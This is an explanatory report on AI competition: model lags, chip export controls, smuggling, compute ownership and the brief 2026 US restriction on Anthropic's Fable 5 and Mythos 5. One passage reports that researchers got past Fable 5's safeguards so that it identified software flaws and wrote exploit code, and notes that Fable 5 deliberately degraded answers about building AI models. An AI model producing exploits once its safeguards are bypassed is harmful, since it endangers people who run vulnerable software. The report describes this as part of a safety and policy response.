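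In 1919 the British company Marconi wanted to buy General Electric's best long-distance transmitters, but American naval officers persuaded General Electric not to sell. General Electric then founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. Within two years RCA had access to the main American radio patents, and its rules limited foreign ownership. This arrangement kept a British company from dominating American radio, but it did not stop Britain or Germany from building their own radio networks. In 1930 the Justice Department sued to break up the group that had grown out of this arrangement.

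A government today could strengthen a favoured AI company in several ways. It can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the United States has several thousand such orders in force. American law also lets the government approve agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. The government can also imprison people for conduct that a company could only sue over. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

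With this kind of help, a company would have less to fear from courts and competition authorities at home, and might keep its domestic rivals out for much longer. But the partners could still clash over price, since a government that buys the technology wants it cheaply, as Wright-Martin discovered. Their legal powers would also do little to stop a foreign laboratory that independently developed the same methods, unless they could deny it the machines it needed.

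## How far rivals lag behind the AI frontier

China has the strongest AI laboratories outside the United States, and for most of 2026 they were roughly half a year behind the American frontier. That is a shorter lead than in most earlier industries and weapons. But AI improves so quickly that a model half a year newer can be much more capable.

Researchers measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones to see how soon the main rival catches up. They also measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to see how soon anyone with enough chips can run something equally good. The two measurements overlap and give similar results because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

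### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were run on different tests. In May 2026, Epoch's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

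For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better. The test was generous to open-weight models, which counted as having caught up if they came out ahead in just 5% of recalculations with randomly resampled results. If they had needed a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores, 8 points, also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

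Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* named GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu, as the best open-weight model it had tested. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

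Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) gives a newer estimate close to that average.

| Comparison | Source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, many tests | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
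| Open-weight and closed models, many tests | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, many tests | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Chinese and American models | ChinaTalk | December 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

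These figures show no clear trend. The lag grew slightly on Epoch's broad index and shrank on AISI's hacking tests. A single release can also change the apparent lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering, only four months after OpenAI's first.

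### Why the true gap may be larger

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and they choose which results to publish. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 with results from 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or advanced mathematics, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). On Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

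Private tests are harder to train for, and open-weight models tend to do worse on them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a poorly configured server can make a model look worse than it is.

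Measuring the lag from release dates also understates the lead, because it leaves out the time when only a laboratory's staff can use a model, as well as models that are never released. Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills later prompted international warnings, was available to Anthropic's staff from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to selected organizations.

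A lag measures how long ago the leader reached the level a rival has just reached. It doesn't predict how long the rival will take to match the leader's current best model, though people often read it that way. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier. China would match the best American model of July in another five months only if both countries improved at the same steady rate, and Mythos Preview was a large jump. On the trend at the time, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. yaroslavvb (2026) makes the same distinction in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but a much better American model was already on sale.

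This may explain why AISI's results seemed to change so soon. AISI found short lags when it compared open-weight models with American ones from before the jump in April. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How rivals keep up with less compute

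80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so a lag of half a year is surprisingly short. This is partly because any given capability gets cheaper to build. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Through the access effect, more actors can afford to reach a given capability. But through the performance effect, everyone, including the best-equipped actor, also gets more from the compute they already have.

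Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a rival has 10, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year for both. After two years, the rival's 10 units do what 90 would have done at the start, so it has nearly reached the old frontier. But the leader's 100 units now do the work of 900, so the rival is still behind by a factor of ten in effective compute. How much that gap matters depends on how much capability extra compute adds, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts that it will add less and less.

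Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. In December 2025, Ho and other co-authors used test scores instead and got a higher rate, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier work. Other estimates from test scores around that time ranged from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

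Estimates based on predicting text leave out the gains from distillation and from everything developers do to a model after its initial training, so they are probably too low for a follower. Estimates based on test scores include those gains, but they also count tuning to the tests and leaked test questions, so they are probably too high.

The expected lag depends heavily on the estimate used for growth in effective compute. If a rival has one sixteenth of the leader's compute, its lag in years is ln 16 / ln g, where g is the factor by which its effective compute grows each year.

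| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Lag if the rival's compute stays fixed | Lag if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 6 months |

(The fourfold growth is an assumption, and the calculation supposes that the rival learns each new method as soon as the leader does.)

Better algorithms may also help the leader more than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to a change in model design that saves more compute in larger training runs.

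### Lags that depend on the leader

Researchers expect compute alone to put China 13 months behind, according to 80,000 Hours, the same figure as in the table's first row. China's actual lag is about half that. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", its term for following American laboratories, as cyclists ride behind a leader to save energy. Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs, adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work, and buy training materials similar to those that American laboratories use.

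80,000 Hours reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, as if China had four times as many chips. This fits the other figures, because if a fourfold increase in compute amounts to 6.5 months, a sixteenfold advantage amounts to 13. But ChinaTalk also refers to the institute's work, so its agreement with 80,000 Hours is weaker confirmation than it seems.

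Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren argues that frontier models' outputs give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but that they aren't the main source of Chinese progress, which wouldn't slow much without them. Even if Beren is right, China could still save a lot of time by following the leader in other ways.

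Recent events may help settle the question. In the autumn of 2026, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories made their models harder to distil. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. Because both changes came at about the same time, it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

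If much of rivals' catching up depends on the leader's models and published methods, the measured lag is a poor guide to how far they would lag under strict secrecy. A leader that stopped selling access to its models and publishing its methods might double its lead, but it would also give up the revenue that pays for its compute.

### What a lag in months is worth

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person would need. scaling01 notes that in software this length has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as its rival can. If the leader's models can complete a 16-hour task, the rival's can complete one that takes a little under six hours. If progress sped up so that the length doubled every two months, the same lag would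 mean a factor of 8, and the rival's models could complete only two-hour tasks.

| Lag | Capability gap if task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 91 times |

If AI speeds up AI research, a rival could therefore shorten its lag and still fall further behind in capability. But a model that can handle tasks 8 times as long may not be 8 times as powerful, because a person can split a long job into pieces that a weaker model can handle.

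Gaps given as percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. A new American model and changes to the index explain some of the difference between these figures. Percentage gaps also shrink as models approach a test's maximum score. If the leader scores 99% and a rival 96%, the gap is only three points, but the rival makes four times as many mistakes.

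### Whether any lead can last

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries shouldn't drop safety rules to win an AI race, partly because the winner's lead won't last. On a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to rapidly falling costs, open publication, researchers changing employers, and export controls that pushed Chinese companies to use their resources more efficiently.

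These figures end in early 2025, and Abiri's other examples include school and university-style tests that the best models had nearly mastered, so any gap on them had to shrink. Chinese models have not closed the gap since then. In Epoch's data, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The United States has thus led for years, although it has rarely been the only country with a given capability for much more than a year. Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority might matter a great deal if it brought a decisive advantage.

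Lennart Heim, one of the three researchers who described the access effect, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that more computing power is a more important advantage than a better model. A country needs chips to run models as well as to train them, so with equally good models, a country with ten times the computing power could have ten times as many AI workers. He estimates that China might need 300,000 of its own leading chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's. An advantage in computing power would matter more as AI systems do more of the work in companies, laboratories and armies.

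Individual companies differ just as widely. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient of AI and wants tighter controls on them, though it would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

Cheaper models could partly offset a shortage of chips. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Prices include profit, so the difference in computing is probably smaller. But if a rival's model needs only a tenth of the compute for a job, the rival can do as many jobs with a tenth of the chips, as long as the weaker model can manage them.

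Nobody has settled how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting this question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead of China before it slowed its own AI development. None had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the goal is the largest lead possible. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, set that goal for advanced chips in 2022.

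## Controlling chips and chip fabrication

The United States has pursued the lead that Sullivan described mainly by keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. Its export controls have been in place for more than four years against a large and determined rival, so they are the best available evidence of how denial works in AI. The United States could attempt this because the supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints.

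### From design software to data centres

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialized software, most of which comes from three companies. A factory called a fab then prints the design onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print with it. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Another factory packages the memory and the processor together, and the finished chips go into data centres, where cloud companies rent out their computing power.

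Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, a market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. The Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which alone contributes 90² = 8,100 points. The other 10% would add 100 points if a single rival held all of it, or 10 points if ten rivals held 1% each. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

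| Step | Leading suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Refining gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies, 90% | Not available |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, 92% | Not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 |
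| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | Not available |
| Cloud data centres | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 |

Some of these shares, including the one for fabrication, come from a 2021 study and may have changed. The index also doesn't show which government can give a supplier orders. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are foreign companies, so the United States needs their governments' help or a legal claim over their products. The United States makes such a claim over many foreign goods made with American technology.

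A high score also doesn't mean that nobody else could do the job. Other countries could extract gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, if they built the plants. By contrast, nobody outside ASML has built a working EUV machine for commercial use, although rivals have had many years to try.

Akimitsu also explains why the owner of a chokepoint has more power when it refuses to sell than when it raises its price. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost. Doubling the price of gallium then raises the chip's cost by only about 0.1%, but a chipmaker that can't get gallium can't make the chip.

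### American controls since 2022

The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules, went much further and restricted AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for advanced fabs.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. A year later the bureau began judging chips by their computing power per unit of area instead of the speed at which they exchange data. Because some chips were reaching China through third countries, it also required licences for chips going to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added HBM and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export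 Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. Officials had normally refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now judge each application separately. Mondaq (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and proof that the sale would not delay American orders. The total computing power sold to China also had to stay below half of what American customers received. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access".

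Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting chips they couldn't buy. 80,000 Hours reports that Tencent has a deal to rent them from the American company Oracle and that ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to limit this. National Law Review (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies based in China, including Macau, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and their foreign subsidiaries.

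A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the limit of 12 million equals about 750 H100s. If these chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit operations, they could train GPT-3 in about 12 days, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for many ordinary uses, but far too little to train a frontier model.

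The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that were renting more than the limit to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among these countries. Computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers is exempt. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

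It is unclear whether the bureau has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, but it now argues that its 2023 rules already banned supplying chips to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the main user, which surprised many companies. The new rule took effect on 19 November, so there is no good evidence yet of how much renting it will prevent.

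### China's share of the world's computing power

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, using customs records to work out where chips ended up. By this estimate, about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 went to China, counting chips made there, and 72% went to the United States.

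Smuggling explains part of the difference between the chips Chinese companies officially own and the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Adding it to the chips Chinese companies officially own raises their share of the world's computing power to about 8%.

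The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling the authorities miss. Allegations in court documents and the press add up to almost 300,000 H100s, but most remain unproven. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Enforcement seems to make a difference. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict its supply of chips, and that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. Proposed location checks built into chips are meant to make such movements easier to detect.

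The controls are only one reason that China has so little computing power. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably buy far fewer chips than the Americans even in an open market. But Chinese companies clearly want more chips than they can get. In 2026 they bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards, usually sold for gaming and design, to use for AI.

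### Chinese chips in late 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which first shipped in 2022.

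Huawei depends on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which can't buy EUV lithography machines and so has to print fine patterns in several passes with older ones. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Memory currently limits Huawei even more than lithography does. Only about 240,000 of its chips in 2026 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American ban took effect. That stockpile will probably run out in 2026, so the purchases delayed the ban's full impact by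 nearly two years.

Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, currently a factor of about 25, would be far larger if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI splits that advantage into how much usable HBM each company can get and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
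| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so the memory shortage should ease. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, partly because TSMC can use EUV machines and SMIC can't. Restricting EUV machines therefore preserves much of the advantage that the United States loses as the memory shortage eases.

Other forecasters expect China to catch up sooner. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will no longer need foreign suppliers of AI processors by 2027 or 2028. But Epoch AI found that even under much more optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. These forecasts could be badly wrong, as American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were. However, the Soviet Union needed only enough material for one bomb, while China would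 have to expand its output many times over to match the United States in computing power.

### Paying a rival to build substitutes

Export controls also protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). More customers also help Huawei improve its software by finding faults in it. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers present, so it went back to Nvidia's.

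Controls can also push a rival towards technology they don't cover. Huawei plans to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of transistors, and it can still import many of the machines it needs for this. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of one such machine, and China's share of its sales rose from 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. Huawei doesn't plan to sell an AI chip with stacked layers until 2030.

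A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a rival can make 4 units of computing power in the first year. If the leader refuses to sell it any chips, the rival's chipmakers get the whole market and double their output each year. If the leader sells it 20 units a year, their output grows by only half each year. The leader's own output starts at 100 and grows 2.5-fold each year, about as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown worldwide since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. (The other numbers are invented.)

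| Year | Rival's new computing power under denial | Rival's new computing power with imports | Leader's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 250 |
| 3 | 16 | 29 | 625 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 | 1,563 |
| 5 | 64 | 40 | 3,906 |

Denial leaves the rival with less new computing power for four years and more in the fifth. A leader who expects those four years to be decisive should refuse to sell, while one who expects a long contest has more reason to hesitate. But even under denial, the rival's output falls from 4% to 1.6% of the leader's. A rival can therefore become self-sufficient and still fall further behind if the leader keeps growing faster.

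This calculation assumes that selling chips would slow the rival's own industry, which may not be true of China. When the United States approved sales of the H200, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it in order to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, according to the Institute for Progress. If the Chinese government will reserve a market for Huawei whatever the United States does, some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. American sales would then do little to weaken Huawei, and any chips that Beijing did let in would add to China's computing power.

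Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has said that the company lost the Chinese market because of export controls, and that selling more chips there would keep Chinese developers using American technology. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the American government began to require a licence for them in April 2025, so Nvidia has good reason to make this argument whether or not it is correct. Controls probably cost Nvidia less while chips are scarce, because other customers will buy what China can't. Nvidia would have more reason to lobby against them if supply caught up with demand.

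The government also now earns money from chip sales to the country it is trying to hold back, because in January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on H200s and similar chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers.

China has used its own chokepoints against the United States, banning gallium exports in 2024 and later cutting off rare earth metals and magnets. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia sell to China again to get those supplies back, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. A government that denies a rival chips may therefore have to give way if the rival can withhold something equally important.

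### Controlling chips at home

China has been able to resist the controls because it is a powerful state. It supports its own chipmakers, lets people sell smuggled chips openly and can retaliate. If a ruler wanted to keep computing power from opponents in his own country, they would have none of these advantages. They couldn't secretly build an advanced fab, which costs billions of dollars and needs equipment from many foreign suppliers. The ruler could also send the police to inspect data centres or cut off their electricity, whereas the United States has to persuade Malaysia to inspect the data centres there.

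Computing power also has few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An American government could gain access to most of it by giving orders to these five companies. But they would also be its most likely domestic challengers, and a government that depended on their data centres might struggle to make them obey.

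Most other rulers would have to import their chips. They could control the supply at the border, but their monopoly would depend on the governments of chip-making countries, which could cut them off.

It would be much harder to stop people from running AI models than from training them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five of them can hold a model the size of GPT-3, and many smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer. American export controls target clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips, so they provide little evidence about whether a government could find every small cluster. A ruler would also have to control the hardware that people already own.

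His opponents might also rent chips abroad over the internet, as Chinese companies do. He could block connections to foreign data centres, though this would do some harm to businesses that use them, or ask other governments to stop the rentals. If a hostile neighbour refused, he would have the same problem the United States had with rented chips, and would need American help to threaten the neighbour's chip supply.

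## Controlling access to frontier models

Someone with a handful of chips could run a powerful AI model if they could get its weights. The developer can keep a new model inside its laboratory, give access only to users it has chosen, or sell access to almost anyone who promises not to build a competing model with it. In each case the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud suppliers control, so the developer can withdraw access later, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

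| Who has access | What outsiders can do | How rivals can still catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff only | Nothing with the model itself | Hire the staff, steal the weights or rediscover the methods |
| Chosen users | Question the model, if they are on the list | The same, plus whatever those users pass on |
| Almost anyone, with a ban on competing | Question the model | The same, plus training on its answers |
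| Everyone (open weights) | Copy, run and alter the model | Start from the model itself |

Anthropic used the first three arrangements in 2026. At first only its own staff could use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding security flaws to be safe for general release, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In April it gave selected organizations access so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. On 9 June it released two versions of a new model. It put Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in a security programme called Project Glasswing.

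*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 also gave degraded answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. A contract that forbids customers from building competitors is useful only if the company detects violations. Degraded answers hinder competitors even if the company never identifies them, but they also hinder academics and others who have no plans to compete.

### The order of 12 June

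Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access either version. The requirement also applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone that day.

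Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same things. If that is right, foreigners could still get every capability in the Amazon report from a supplier outside American control, despite the order. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at hacking than any other model.

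The order disrupted American companies as well as foreign ones. The National Law Review advised businesses to look for software that sent requests to the two models automatically, since a foreign employee might be using them without knowing it. Legion, a California legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. The company argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

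On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cites reports that the partners numbered about 100 organizations. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," though he did not object to safety testing.

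The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance security-related capabilities, along with staff and significant computing power to test them. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique from the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

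Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July. The controls had lasted only 18 days, too short to show whether they would have slowed any rival, but they showed how quickly a government can cut off worldwide access to a model whose weights stay on a few companies' computers.

### Why the legal grounds were new

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter against an AI model. These letters let the department require one company to get a licence without making a rule for the whole industry. It had used one in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), by Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, describes the use of such a letter against an AI model as unprecedented.

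The letter cited two legal powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department's use of these powers was new in several ways.

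- It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights. The legal definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't say what that item was.
- It treated answering questions over the internet as an export, even though the weights never left the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if they transfer no technology or source code.
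- It used a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. A British programmer in London therefore needed a licence, while a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California did not. The Review also suggests that Anthropic had a plausible defence, because the regulations exempt some software that is already widely available.

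In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. No court settled the matter, because Legion dropped its case after the department withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). According to WilmerHale, a bill to give the department clear power over remote access had still not become law in November, when the department claimed a similar power over rented chips.

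### Weights and open release

The United States came close to having a standing rule on model weights in January 2025, when BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, included controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its AI Diffusion Rule. They would have been the first American export controls on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a capability that anyone can download.

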